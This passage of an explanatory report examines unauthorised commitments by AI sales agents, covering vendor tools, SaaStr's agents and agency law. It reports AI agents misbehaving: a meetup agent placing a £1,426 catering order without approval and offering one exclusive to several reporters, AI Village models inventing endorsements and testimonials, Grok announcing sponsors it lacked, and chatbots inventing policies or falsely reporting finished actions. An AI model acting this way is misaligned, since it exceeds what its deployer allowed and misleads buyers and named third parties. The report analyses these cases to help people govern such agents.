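# Unauthorised commitments by AI sales and marketing agents in business-to-business selling

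## How AI agents sell and market on a company's behalf

An AI sales agent is software, built on a language model, that writes to possible customers, answers their questions and books meetings with them in a company's name. Like other AI agents, it can take actions through tools, such as sending an email or changing a database entry, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Companies that sell to other companies (business-to-business, or B2B, selling) now give AI agents work that junior sales staff used to do. Some of these agents have made unauthorised commitments, promising things that the company running them (the deployer) never allowed, such as a lower price, a speaking slot at a conference or a published article.

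### The job and its tools

In many B2B companies, several people share a sale. A sales development representative (SDR) starts by finding companies that might buy, writing to or phoning someone there, and judging whether the interest is serious enough to pass on to a more senior colleague. That colleague, usually an account executive, negotiates and closes the deal. Salespeople call a possible buyer a "lead" or "prospect", and they call the SDR's check "qualifying". With one common checklist, BANT, they check whether the lead has a budget, the authority to buy, a need and a timeline.

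Outbound work means contacting people who have not asked to be contacted, typically with a "cold" email. The email has to give a stranger some reason to reply, so it is tempting to offer a lot. Inbound work means answering people who made contact first, by filling in a form, requesting a demonstration or opening a chat window. They have questions, often about price, and want immediate answers.

Most of this work runs through a customer relationship management system (CRM), a shared database of contacts, deals and past messages. An email tool connected to the CRM and the company's mailboxes sends a planned series of messages, following up at intervals until the lead answers. The company's website may also have a chat agent. Older chat agents picked from scripted replies, but those built on a language model write each new reply from the company's web pages, its documents and any CRM data about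 the visitor.

An AI SDR is an AI agent that does the SDR's work with these tools. IBM sells products in this category, and its *Beyond automation* describes software that picks whom to contact, writes the messages, adjusts them to the replies, answers common questions (including ones about pricing) and puts meetings on a salesperson's calendar. In IBM's description, people still handle ambiguous cases, build relationships and close deals.

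### The path of one message

Suppose a manager at a machine-parts firm signs up for a webinar by entering a name, an employer and an email address in a form, which creates a lead in the CRM. The next steps depend on the product. Microsoft has published one of the clearer accounts of them, for the Sales Qualification Agent in its CRM, Dynamics 365 Sales.

Much of the outcome depends on choices an administrator made before the lead existed. Microsoft's *Configure Sales Qualification Agent* covers these choices: a description of the company and its products, criteria for which leads the agent should take, instructions for its emails, the documents and websites it may draw on, and the conditions for handing a lead to a person. The administrator also connects the CRM to the company's mail server; without that connection, the agent writes no outreach. Salesforce has its customers give the sales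 agent its own account, with permissions, much as they would for a new employee.

When the new lead fits the criteria, the agent retrieves the record, adds research on the person and their employer, and compares the result with a profile of the customers the company wants. The language model then receives the record, the research and the administrator's instructions as text and drafts an email, which has not yet been sent.

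The customer chooses whether that draft goes through an approval step, a point at which a person must agree before anything is sent. In Microsoft's "research-only" mode, a seller reads the email and decides whether to send it. In "research and engage" mode, the agent sends it. HubSpot, another CRM supplier, offers the same choice for its Prospecting Agent. Either a person reviews three emails and starts the sending by hand, or the agent writes and sends all three without review, with a footer disclosing that AI helped to write them.

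To send an email, the model produces a structured request containing an address, a subject line and a body, and ordinary program code passes the request to the mail server. The server can check that the account may send mail, but it has no information about what the company allows anyone to promise. The recipient gets an email from the company's own domain, which may look almost the same as one an employee typed.

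If the lead doesn't reply, the agent follows up. If the lead does, the software passes the reply to the model, which classifies the lead's interest and writes an answer. Microsoft's agent can ask clarifying questions, check the BANT criteria, hand promising leads to a seller and notify a supervisor about the ones it drops. Salesforce's *AI for Lead Qualification* describes a simpler version, in which the agent replies to a lead with a meeting link and copies in the human representative. Salesforce also logs the agent's activity in the lead's history, so the next person or program to open the record can read what the agent wrote, including any errors.

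An agent's replies are harder to control than its first messages. Microsoft has administrators run a simulation before launch and review the outreach emails. This is a sensible check on first messages, but they cannot review answers to questions that prospects have not yet asked, such as whether they could get 20 per cent off by signing this month. Stopping Microsoft's agent prevents new leads from entering, but the agent keeps working on existing leads until it hands them to a seller or places them on a supervisor's dashboard.

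On a website the process is shorter, because visitors can ask a question and get an answer in one visit. SaaStr, a conference and media company for founders of software businesses, runs a chat agent named Amelia AI on its event site. According to Salesforce's *SaaStr events run on agentic support*, the software matches a visitor with CRM data on company, job title and budget before the visitor types anything. The agent asks likely sponsors about their goals, suggests a package and books a meeting with a salesperson. It answers questions from founders who want a ticket and gives them a discount code. It then adds the new lead to the CRM, and the whole exchange can take place without an employee.

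All of these descriptions come from suppliers, so they are poor evidence of how reliably the software works, though they are good evidence of what it can do and which settings exist.

### What limits a human salesperson

Human salespeople also promise too much, and companies had controls against it long before language models. One common control is tiered approval for discounts. At one company, a representative might be free to take 10 per cent off the list price but need a manager's approval for 20 per cent and the finance chief's for anything deeper. Quoting software, often sold as CPQ ("configure, price, quote"), turns these tiers into a fixed rule, meaning a limit that ordinary program code enforces. The representative picks products and quantities, the software calculates the price, and a quote below the minimum price goes to a manager before the customer can have it. The last step is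 an order form, which lists what the customer gets and at what price, and which only certain employees may sign.

SaaStr's *The Agents Episode #006* (2026), a tour of the company's software, describes why a company would want AI sales agents. Its examples are representatives who forget the discount code, or who panic when a deal starts to slip and raise the discount from 20 to 34 per cent. In SaaStr's *Meet Our Agents*, the software marks a deal as won and sends the invoice once the customer has signed the contract.

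Quoting software is of little use for a keynote slot that is not for sale. Usually, an events team or programme committee picks conference speakers, an editor decides which articles a publication runs, and a salesperson can at most pass on a request. SaaStr, for example, sends speaker requests to a formal committee.

These controls apply late, when the company issues a quote, an order form or a printed programme. They do not stop an SDR from telling a prospect in an earlier email that a discount or a panel seat should be no problem. At that stage, the SDR is restrained by training, a sense of whose decision it is, and the thought of having to explain the promise to the events team. One person can also write only so many emails in a day, which limits the number of such promises. An AI agent with a mailbox can make the same promise, and its deployer has to spell out, in instructions or code,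 much of what a new employee would pick up from colleagues.

### SaaStr as an example of scale

Few companies have handed over as much of this work as SaaStr, or written about it as openly. According to Salesforce, SaaStr has three full-time employees and more than 20 AI agents that read and write to one shared CRM. The description of a talk by founder and chief executive Jason Lemkin at the company's May 2026 conference lists 30 agents, managed by the equivalent of 1.2 people (SaaStr, 2026). In *Meet Our Agents*, the company says it cut the number from a peak near 30 to about 20 because agents with overlapping jobs gave conflicting answers to the same question. The move to agents began when the last two sales representatives quit during an earlier conference and Lemkin decided not to hire more. SaaStr says its three employees and the agents now do work that once took more than 20 employees,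 and that its chief AI officer, Amelia Lerutte, spends 30 per cent of her time managing the agents.

SaaStr divides the work among its agents roughly as a sales department would. Amelia AI handles inbound visitors, using software from Qualified, which Salesforce has since bought. Salesforce's Agentforce writes to old leads that the sales staff never followed up. Ava, an agent from Artisan, contacts past sponsors and attendees, and an agent from Monaco writes to strangers. Another agent, which SaaStr built itself, emails about 150 existing sponsors and collects their logos and other materials. SaaStr limits what several of the agents may do, including through about 15 written rules for Amelia AI.

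SaaStr and Salesforce both report that, for the 2026 conference, Amelia AI booked 614 meetings from about 402,000 conversations, or roughly one meeting per 650 conversations, on a site with some 2.25 million sessions. Salesforce calls these "conversations" and SaaStr calls them "interactions", but neither explains how it counts them, so a one-line question about badge collection may count the same as a long talk about sponsorship. The average deal under discussion was worth about $85,000. SaaStr points out that not all the meetings led to sales, and elsewhere puts the closed business at over $1 million, a small fraction of what 614 deals of that size would bring.

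SaaStr reports that its AI agents send 70,000 outbound emails a month, up from 7,000 when people sent them. Reading them all at thirty seconds each would take about 580 hours a month, more than the full working time of the company's three people. The company therefore cannot rely on employees reading every email to prevent unauthorised promises.

All of these numbers come from SaaStr and its supplier Salesforce, which both benefit when the numbers are large. SaaStr sells sponsorship to companies that make this kind of software. Its tour of the agents ends by inviting AI vendors to sponsor its podcast, and the email figure comes from an advertisement for a conference talk. The staffing and the order of magnitude are plausible, but the exact figures are less trustworthy.

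Vercel, which sells web development tools, offers a less extreme case. *Vercel's AI Sales Agent* (Tunguz, 2025) quotes the company's chief operating officer, Jeanne Grosser, on how it went in six weeks from ten SDRs handling inbound leads to one. The remaining SDR checks the agent's work, and the other nine moved to outbound selling. Grosser reported that the share of leads turning into sales opportunities held steady. This too is a company's account of its own project, relayed by an investor.

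### How common such agents are

Figures from organisations that do not sell sales agents suggest that SaaStr is unusual. The broadest figures come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 per cent of US firms used AI in some business function. The most common function was sales and marketing, where 52 per cent of those firms used it, or about 9 per cent of all firms. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10 per cent. But the question covered all kinds of AI, so a shop that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot counts the same as a company whose software writes to prospects without supervision.

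Marketing departments at larger companies are further along. In The CMO Survey's *Marketing Contracts Under Economic Pressure Despite Growing Value and AI Gains* (2026), a non-commercial survey whose sponsors include Duke University, 188 US marketing leaders described in January how their companies use AI. The survey found that 48.9 per cent used AI-powered marketing automation and 39.9 per cent used chatbots or virtual assistants for customer service. Only 12.8 per cent used AI to select the "next best offer" for a customer, which is closer to the decisions that can cost a company money.

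The nearest figure for agents in the strict sense comes from McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI and so has some interest in the subject. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June, defining agents as systems that plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Forty per cent of respondents at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more reported agents past the pilot stage in at least one function, against 22 per cent at smaller ones. Across all respondents, 8 per cent reported agents past the pilot stage in marketing and sales. That figure does not separate agents that send their own messages from agents that only draft them for a person to send.

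## What counts as a commitment and what makes it unauthorised

A commitment is a message or act by an AI agent that gives the recipient reason to expect that the deployer will do or give something. It is unauthorised if the deployer had not allowed the agent to make it, whether or not a court would enforce it.

US lawyers define a promise similarly. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law (reproduced by Open Casebook), a promise is a display of intention that justifies the other party "in understanding that a commitment has been made". Computer scientists use a more formal version. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides a commitment into six parts: who owes something, to whom, what they owe, on what condition, by when, and what would release them. The paper covers promises that a chatbot makes to its own user, so the chatbot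 owes. In sales, the deployer owes, and salespeople often leave the condition and the date vague.

### Commitments and similar statements

Suppose a company makes warehouse scanners and hosts a yearly customer conference. Its AI agent writes to a logistics firm, "You'll have a place on the Thursday panel." That is a plain promise, and the firm can start planning around it.

If an agent writes "Our scanners work at minus 30 degrees" and the scanners don't, the agent has made a false statement of fact. The buyer may have a complaint, but the agent was describing the product, not what the company will do.

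A misstated policy is harder to classify, but it is also a commitment when the supposed rule would give the recipient something. If an agent writes "Customers can return any scanner within 60 days for a full refund" when the real limit is 30 days, a buyer who reads it will expect a refund on day 50. In the best-known example, which comes from consumer sales, Air Canada's chatbot told a traveller that he could apply for a bereavement fare up to 90 days after flying, which the airline's policy did not allow. Hinojosa recounts in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the traveller won his claim for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement.

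"Would you like to talk about sponsoring the conference?" commits the company to a conversation at most. "We can supply 200 scanners at $400 each" is an offer, which the logistics firm can turn into a contract by accepting, although the seller can normally withdraw it before then. A firm offer, such as "We'll hold that price until 31 March", removes that freedom. Under section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for US states, a merchant who gives such an assurance about goods in a signed writing cannot withdraw the offer during the stated time, up to three months, even if the buyer has paid nothing for the option. The Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Firm offers* has this wording, while the amended text in the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-205* replaces "signed writing" with "signed record", which fits email better. The section covers goods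 such as scanners, but not panel seats.

An acceptance is easier to overlook because it need not name a price. If the logistics firm proposes $350 per scanner and the agent replies "Agreed, let's go ahead", the agent may have completed a contract. A manager who searches the agent's emails for dollar amounts would miss that reply.

Finally, an agent can act as well as write. It can create and send a discount code ("Your code for 20 per cent off is SCAN20"), or publish a customer's article on the company's site. The recipient already has the benefit, so the company can only correct the error by taking it back.

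An agent may also report an action that never happened, for example by writing "Your article is now live" when no such page exists. Tang and colleagues found such false reports in 8.7 per cent of replies from four small open-weight models that had no tools and no information about their own limits. They found none in 5,860 replies from OpenAI's larger GPT-6.1 Sol, though that model also graded the replies. The test requests were for things like reminders and callbacks, so the percentages cannot be applied to sales.

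### Permission and authority

Tang and colleagues ask whether an agent can keep its promise, which is a separate question from whether anyone allowed the promise. An agent with no way to alert the sales team may be allowed to write "A colleague will call you tomorrow", but nobody will call. The company can honour a working discount code for half off, but may never have agreed to the discount.

Judging whether a commitment is unauthorised requires separating technical permission, which is what the software lets the agent do, from the work that the organisation has actually assigned. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) draws this distinction and explains that assigned work depends on process and review, with no software to enforce it. In Kanchi's example, an engineer who has access to every system restarts another team's service unasked, which is an unauthorised change even though nothing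 blocked it.

Actual authority is what the deployer has allowed. The term comes from the law of agency, which covers people who act for others. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a legal agent has actual authority for an act if they reasonably believe, from what the principal (the person they act for) has told or shown them, that the principal wants it done. The principal may grant this authority expressly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that it may also be implied by the agent's position, by custom, or by what naturally goes with an express instruction.

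Apparent authority is what an outsider may reasonably believe the principal has allowed, because of how the principal has behaved. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual and apparent authority both require a reasonable belief that traces back to the principal, but for actual authority the belief is the agent's and for apparent authority it is the outsider's. An agent cannot create apparent authority on its own, as the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for US federal courts, states explicitly. An AI agent therefore does not gain apparent authority by writing "I am authorised to offer you this". That authority depends on the company's own conduct, such as giving the agent a job title and an address on its domain.

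An AI agent is not a person, so these legal terms apply to it only by analogy. They still describe real differences. For a 20 per cent discount on scanners, an agent could have any one of the three without the other two:

| The agent has only | Situation |
|---|---|
| Technical permission | The software lets the agent create a 20 per cent code. The sales director allows 10 per cent at most, and has told the buyer in writing that only she can go higher. |
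| Actual authority | The director has approved 20 per cent for this buyer. The software still blocks any code above 10 per cent, and the website tells visitors that the agent cannot discuss prices. |
| Apparent authority | The company introduces the agent to buyers as its pricing desk. Its instructions forbid all discounts, and the software blocks every code. |

Even in the last situation, the agent can write "You'll get 20 per cent off", because that takes only an email account. Blocking the discount code doesn't stop the agent from telling a buyer that they will get the discount.

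### Four ways of lacking authority

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses "mandate" for the record of what an AI agent may do for someone: its goals, scope, duration, tolerance for risk and other constraints. The person who gave the mandate can revoke it. Few companies write all of this down for a sales agent, but the idea helps show how a promise can fall outside what the company allowed.

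A promise is clearly unauthorised if the company had forbidden it, as when an agent promises a speaking slot despite instructions never to do so.

A commitment can be unauthorised because it exceeds a limit. For example, an agent allowed to give 10 per cent off gives 20, or offers three free months when the company allows one. In these cases the company wanted the agent to make this kind of promise, but a smaller one.

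An agent may promise something its company never considered, such as a guest article when its instructions were to book meetings. The lack of a rule doesn't by itself determine whether the promise was authorised because, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out, written instructions may not give the full extent of an agent's authority. The law also recognises implied authority, which covers what the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. Hinojosa leaves this out and equates a chatbot's actual authority with its protocols and scripts. An agent that books meetings may surely offer a call on Tuesday at ten, even if its instructions don't mention specific times, but it doesn't need to offer a guest article to book a meeting.

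Many promises fall between these two, such as an offer to pay for the buyer's train ticket. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), AI agents will have to interpret incomplete instructions much as people do, and people must sometimes go back and ask. A workable test is what a sensible new employee would have understood from the same instructions, since it makes little sense to ask what a language model reasonably believed.

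A promise can also be unauthorised because the company once allowed it but the permission has lapsed. For example, an agent might offer a spring discount on 3 April when the discount ended on 31 March. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authority drift" for cases in which software comes to permit more than someone originally authorised, or permits it for longer. A discount code that still works in April is a small example.

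Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent's authority ends on the agreed date, but if the principal revokes it early, the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice. Suppose the sales director cancels the discount in a Monday meeting and nobody changes the AI agent's instructions. By analogy, the agent would still have authority on Tuesday, and the people who failed to update it would have made the mistake. Apparent authority can last even longer, because buyers who saw the spring advertisement have no reason to know that anything changed.

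### Hard cases

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool from the startup Anysphere, were logged out whenever they switched devices. One wrote to customer support and got a reply from "Sam", an AI bot. Fisher (2025) reports in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* that the bot said Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription". No such rule existed. Users announced on Reddit that they were cancelling, and the company took about three hours to correct the bot. eWeek quotes cofounder Michael Truell as writing, "We have no such policy". Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that he also apologised and said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

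"Sam" invented a restriction and made no commitment, although people often mention this case alongside Air Canada's. Nobody who read the email could expect Anysphere to do or give anything more than before. Had "Sam" written that each subscription covers ten devices, customers would have had a promise to hold the company to. The invented rule still did harm, though neither Fisher nor Goldman could say how many people cancelled. A company that watches only for unauthorised commitments would miss an error like this one.

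"I'm sure we can find you a slot" is hard to classify for a different reason. It names no day or session, and "I'm sure" could be mere friendliness. Most readers would discount it in a cold email. But suppose the logistics firm has just written that it will sponsor the conference only if its chief executive can speak. The same words then give the firm good reason to expect a slot, so they are a commitment, even if too vague for a court to enforce.

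People can make such judgements consistently. When two people used a written protocol to classify the same 100 chatbot replies for Tang and colleagues, they agreed almost completely (a kappa score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The study's automated checker scored only 0.70 against the human labels, typically because it misclassified a polite refusal or a clarifying question as an empty promise. Software that scans outgoing sales emails for promises will probably make similar errors.

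Permission to give a discount includes limits on who may receive it. If a company allows 20 per cent off for charities and its agent offers that discount to a bank, the agent has exceeded its permission even though the percentage was correct. This changes if the company's own CRM wrongly lists the bank as a charity. A human employee who relied on that record would reasonably believe that the company wanted the discount given, and so would have had actual authority.

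A manager may also approve a promise afterwards. For example, the agent promises the logistics firm a panel seat, and the events team finds one without the firm learning that there was a problem. Lawyers call this approval ratification, and it can bind the company as though it had allowed the promise from the start. But the American Law Institute's test for actual authority depends on the time of the act, when nobody had allowed the promise, so it is better to count it as unauthorised. A company that counts only the promises it refused to keep will overestimate its agent's reliability, especially if its staff are good at finding ways to keep the others.

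### Whether a machine can promise anything

One might object that a language model intends nothing, so it cannot promise anything, with or without authority. This objection has support from the "normative power" theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Promises* (2008), which hold that people bind themselves directly, by acts they intend to have that effect. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) considers the same objection to the idea that chatbots can assert things. Ants that happen to trace a true sentence in the sand have asserted nothing, because they did not intend to say anything. Williams and Bayne think chatbots fall somewhere between the ants and an adult speaker, roughly as toddlers do.

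An unauthorised commitment is one that the company did not endorse, so the reply that the software merely speaks for its deployer fails for such commitments. The reply rests on a comparison with a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She says the words, but the request is his. Williams and Bayne answer that a general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody in the father's position. A sales agent does, since it writes in a company's name, but they accept the comparison only where an organisation endorses everything its system produces, as a police department might with automated traffic fines.

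Separating the speaker's intention from the recipient's reasonable expectation is more convincing. A logistics firm that reads "You'll have a place on the Thursday panel" has the same reason to book a hotel whether an employee or a language model wrote the sentence. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) includes a similar argument that if an airport loudspeaker announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, it is hard to see why the same words from a computer should not be one.

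Contract law already works largely this way. It measures a party's intention by what a reasonable person would take that intention to be, as Ayres and Balkin (2024) explain in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They cite a Connecticut statute under which the two sides' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it. In their view, the people and companies that use the software are always the responsible parties. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, likewise separate an AI system's legal status from the question of who answers for its conduct. A company can therefore have made a commitment even if the model intends nothing.

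Some theories explain promises through the expectations they create in the recipient. Critics object that advice and warnings also create expectations but bind nobody. They also call the explanation circular, because the recipient trusts the promise because it binds, but it binds only because the recipient trusts it. Circularity is less of a problem in business, where buyers have independent reasons to expect performance, such as a supplier's wish to keep its customers. The objection about advice is stronger and shows that an expectation alone does not prove that the company owes anything, which is why a message can be a commitment without being binding.

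The expectation also has to be reasonable. Hinojosa describes a Reddit post about a customer who reportedly spent an hour talking a small UK company's chatbot into an 80 per cent discount. That customer had much less reason to expect the discount than someone offered it unprompted.

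## Promises of speaking slots, sponsor benefits, partnerships and published content

A company can usually honour an AI agent's mistaken promise of a 20 per cent discount by accepting a smaller profit, but it may be unable to honour a promised conference speaking slot, because the programme is full or the people who choose the speakers say no. Guest articles, joint marketing and partnerships raise similar problems. Most of the evidence about AI agents making such promises comes from experiments and from one company's remarks about its own software. The evidence includes no confirmed case of an AI SDR promising a speaking slot.

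### How these promises differ from discounts

An event has a limited number of speaking slots, whereas a company can send a discount code to any number of buyers, at a cost that rises with each sale. According to Salesforce, SaaStr's main conference, SaaStr Annual, has more than 100 sessions and 150 sponsors, so SaaStr might well run out of sessions before every sponsor had one, even if it invited nobody else to speak.

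A slot is also valuable partly because sponsors can't buy it, so the audience assumes that speakers were chosen for what they know. SaaStr states in its event rules that sponsors never receive speaking slots, that a Speaker Committee picks everyone on the main content tracks, and that tying those choices to sponsorship would make the event worse for everyone, including sponsors. Sponsors' executives may still speak if the committee picks them independently, and sponsors can run certain workshops separate from the main programme. If an AI agent gives a sponsor a place on a main track, it also harms the other speakers, because their own places now look as if someone might have paid for them.

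Quoting software has no list price to check when a speaking slot is not for sale, and an old price can mislead. In a 2022 brochure, SaaStr offered a $350,000 sponsorship package that included a 20-minute speaking slot, "subject to editorial approval". This seems to conflict with its current rule against selling speaking slots, unless the slot was a sponsor workshop under another name. An AI agent that retrieved the brochure would find written support for a promise that SaaStr now forbids. A salesperson who remembered the old package could make the same mistake, but a colleague would probably have mentioned the new rule.

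The people who choose speakers also apply conditions that a salesperson may not know. SaaStr wants talks that nobody has given elsewhere, rarely invites the same speaker two years in a row, and may cancel a panel that is not diverse. SaaStr's *Speaker Submissions Are Currently Open* says that the company will reply only to applicants who interest it, and that it may ask someone who proposed a talk to join a panel instead. Under these rules, an AI agent could truthfully offer a sponsor only an explanation of how to apply.

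Published content and partnerships are less scarce but depend just as much on other people. A website has room for any number of guest articles, but an editor has to agree to publish each one. An integration, which is software that connects two companies' products, takes engineers' time at both companies. Joint marketing puts another company's name next to the deployer's, and that company may object. Keeping any of these promises could take several people weeks, even though the AI agent can write it in one sentence.

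These promises are also awkward to withdraw. A buyer who loses a discount can reconsider at the new price, but someone who was promised a speaking slot may already have told the board, turned down another conference and booked a flight. The company can reimburse the flight, but the speaker still has to explain to colleagues why the talk is off.

### The Manchester meetup

The fullest example of AI agents dealing with outsiders over an event comes from a student project in England, which was closer to a community meetup than to business-to-business selling. The free technology meetup took place at a Motel One hotel in central Manchester on 1 April 2026. On the event's page, OpenClaw Manchester (2026) credits an AI agent named Gaskell with organising it "entirely". But Semafor, a news outlet that Gaskell approached for coverage, describes seven AI agents overseen by three people. Gaskell ran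 on a model from Anthropic and on OpenClaw, the agent software that gave the meetup its name.

The most expensive commitment in Semafor's account was a £1,426 catering order, which one of the other six agents placed without approval. The agent then lost its access to email. The order was a promise to pay a supplier rather than a promise to a customer. Admission was free, so ticket sales could not have covered the bill. Semafor does not report whether the caterer accepted the order or whether anyone paid. The event page mentions drinks but no food.

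The agent could place the order because it had an email account, which it lost only afterwards. The three people therefore had some control over their agents, but they used it too late to prevent this commitment. Somebody notices the sum on a £1,426 order, but a promise of a speaking slot has no amount attached, and an organiser might not notice it until the speaker asks about arrangements for the event.

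Gaskell offered Semafor an "exclusive" on the event after offering the same exclusive to other reporters. An exclusive is a promise that no other outlet will get the story, so it can be given to only one. Semafor's reporter called this a mistake that would get a human publicist into trouble. The reporter does not say whether any of the three people had approved the pitch, so the offer may have been authorised. If one of them had told Gaskell to offer exclusives, its mistake was offering the same one to more than one reporter; otherwise, it should not have offered one at all.

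Khubair Nazir, the 19-year-old student behind the project, told Semafor that he was still experimenting. He called the technology great but very new, and mentioned its small context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. A small window might explain why an agent loses track of whom it has already written to. It explains the catering order less well, because an agent doesn't need a long memory to ask for approval before spending money.

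The meetup's page also lists sponsors, including Motel One, the data company Upstash and the consultancy Equal Experts, and has a link for other prospective sponsors. Lewis Crawford of Equal Experts was scheduled to give a ten-minute talk, and the agenda includes a thank-you to Upstash in connection with a raffle. Nothing on the page connects the talk to the sponsorship, and firms that help with small meetups often have something to present. Still, an outsider who saw a sponsor's employee on the agenda could reasonably think that sponsors might get to speak, which is the impression SaaStr's rule exists to prevent.

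A sponsor would also have had good reason to believe Gaskell. The page calls Gaskell "Organiser & Host" and an "event director", and lists it among the speakers. Such a title can create apparent authority, although if Gaskell wrote the description itself, that authority depends on the three people having left it up. Semafor's account does not cover what Gaskell told the sponsors, or what the three people had read before the agents' messages went out, so it does not establish what each sponsor relied on when it agreed to help.

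### An invitation for the wrong week

SaaStr's best-documented mistake of this kind is smaller, but it happened in real selling. In a post about companies that don't know what their representatives are saying, SaaStr reports that one of its own AI SDRs invited a prospect to meet "next week" at the company's conference, which was taking place that same week. SaaStr adds that a person would have caught the error in thirty seconds, but that nobody was watching.

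This invitation is a minor commitment that someone from SaaStr will be at the venue on the days named. SaaStr wanted its AI SDR to invite people to the event, but the agent got the date wrong and offered meetings for after the conference had ended, which no one had authorised. A prospect who believed the email would have missed the event, and one who knew the dates would have realised that SaaStr wasn't checking the agent's emails. The post does not mention what this prospect did.

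An obvious precaution, such as a rule against promising speaking slots, discounts or free tickets, would not have caught this error, because the email promises none of them. The only way to find the error is to compare "next week" with the calendar. Ordinary code can do that for a date in a form, but has more trouble with a date in a friendly sentence.

In the same post, SaaStr describes a human case that is in some ways worse. A public relations agency told SaaStr never to contact its client again, because one of the client's executives had had "a terrible experience". Some weeks later that executive got in touch to say he had enjoyed working with SaaStr and wanted to do more. He had no idea what the agency had written in his name. SaaStr doesn't know why the agency did it, but suspects the agency was looking after its own interests.

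The agency ended a relationship, whereas an AI SDR might promise one, but the executive was in the same position as a deployer who never reads the outgoing mail. People clearly make this kind of error without software too. The story also suggests that such errors come to light by chance. SaaStr learned the truth only because the executive happened to write directly, and the post says that most people in that position don't.

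### Invented partners and sponsors

An AI agent can also claim a partnership that does not exist to impress someone else. This is a false statement of fact, not a commitment, because the recipient is not the supposed partner. It still matters here because the recipient may agree to something because of the claim, and the named partner has not agreed to anything.

The clearest record comes from AI Village, a project that gives AI models computers and email accounts and lets them work in public view. In one exercise, the models had to reduce global poverty, and one of them built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how four Claude models promoted the tool to charities. Only Heifer International replied, and both of its replies were rejections. One model told the others that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated"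 it. Within tens of emails, another model was telling charities that Heifer had validated the tool and was "deploying globally", although that model's own notes recorded the rejection.

The same models then promoted a puzzle game to journalists and podcast hosts. One falsely claimed that many teachers were already using the game in class, and another made up testimonials. This time there was no rejection letter to misread, so the false endorsements cannot all have come from one misunderstanding. AI Village found that the emails tended to start out accurate and become less so after about five to ten messages.

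The four models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, and AI Village judged that most contained errors or inventions. Few did any damage, because the models had also invented most of the email addresses and only a few dozen messages reached anyone. An AI SDR working from a CRM has real addresses, so its emails would arrive. On the other hand, the four models date from 2025 and had unusually loose instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each sent seven emails in these exercises. All of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were truthful, while some of GPT-5's contained made-up endorsements. Seven emails each are too few to rank the two models, particularly if inventions tend to begin after the fifth email.

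In a second experiment, Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, gave each of four AI models a radio station, $20 and the task of making a profit. Barrett Media (2026), a trade publication for broadcasters, reports that the stations together earned a few hundred dollars in about six months, and that the only real sponsorship deal, won by Gemini, was worth $45. Grok announced sponsors on air that it did not have. Gadget Review's *AI Radio Hosts Turn Into Unhinged Conspiracy Machines* notes that Andon Labs' records contain no matching payments.

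A radio sponsor pays to have its name read out. If any of the companies Grok named was real, it received for free what Gemini's sponsor had paid $45 for, along with an association it had never agreed to. Publishing an article or putting a logo on an event page also delivers the benefit directly, so there may have been no separate promise beforehand that a reviewer could have stopped.

The two experiments show that language models have claimed partners and sponsors they did not have, in writing and on air, when such a claim would help with the task. Neither experiment involved business-to-business selling, and both teams deliberately let the models act freely to see what they would do. But such claims would also help an AI sales development representative, because prospects often ask who else has signed up.

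### The missing case of a promised slot

Salesforce's *Agentic outreach turns SaaStr’s warm leads into $2.7 million in sales* reports that SaaStr bars Hexi, the AI agent that writes to its neglected leads, from promising speaking slots. SaaStr's website agent must also pass speaker requests to the committee. The ban is good evidence that SaaStr recognised the risk of an agent promising a slot, but it doesn't show that any agent ever did. Salesforce does not say whether SaaStr wrote the rule after an incident or as a precaution.

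SaaStr would understandably worry about Hexi in particular. Hexi wrote more than 3,000 emails to over 1,000 people who had once asked about sponsorship, tickets or partnerships and had never heard back. They have some reason to be annoyed, and offering a speaking slot would be a generous way to apologise. Hexi also draws on nine years of CRM history, including the year of the $350,000 package.

The closest example to a real failure involves Lindsay, an AI agent that answered attendees' questions at SaaStr's London conference. During testing before the conference, Lindsay invented scheduling availability for the event, though no recipient relied on it. SaaStr's chief AI officer added an instruction to admit uncertainty instead, and Salesforce reports no further trouble, though it also sells the software. An agent that makes up free meeting times could presumably also make up a free place on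 a panel.

These accounts also don't include an AI SDR that offered a podcast place, a guest article, joint marketing or an integration. This is weak evidence that such offers are rare, because many could go unreported. A prospect who gets an implausible offer in a cold email will probably delete it. If the prospect accepts, the deployer will usually explain that there was a mix-up, and a deployer that has just apologised to a sponsor has little reason to publish the story. Even a company as open as SaaStr is unlikely to publish every mistake its agents make.

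### One slot promised to three sponsors

In this invented example, the warehouse-scanner company is planning its yearly conference, and one of the four places on the Thursday panel is still free. Its AI agent is discussing $20,000 sponsorships with three companies in separate email threads. The agent does not see the other threads when it answers one, and the CRM has no field for panel places. Nobody on the events team has authorised the agent to offer a place.

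| Sponsor | What the AI agent writes | What the sponsor does | What the sponsor can reasonably expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics firm | Monday: "You'll have the last place on the Thursday panel." | Signs up, having said that it would sponsor only if its chief executive could speak, and books her flight | A place on the panel |
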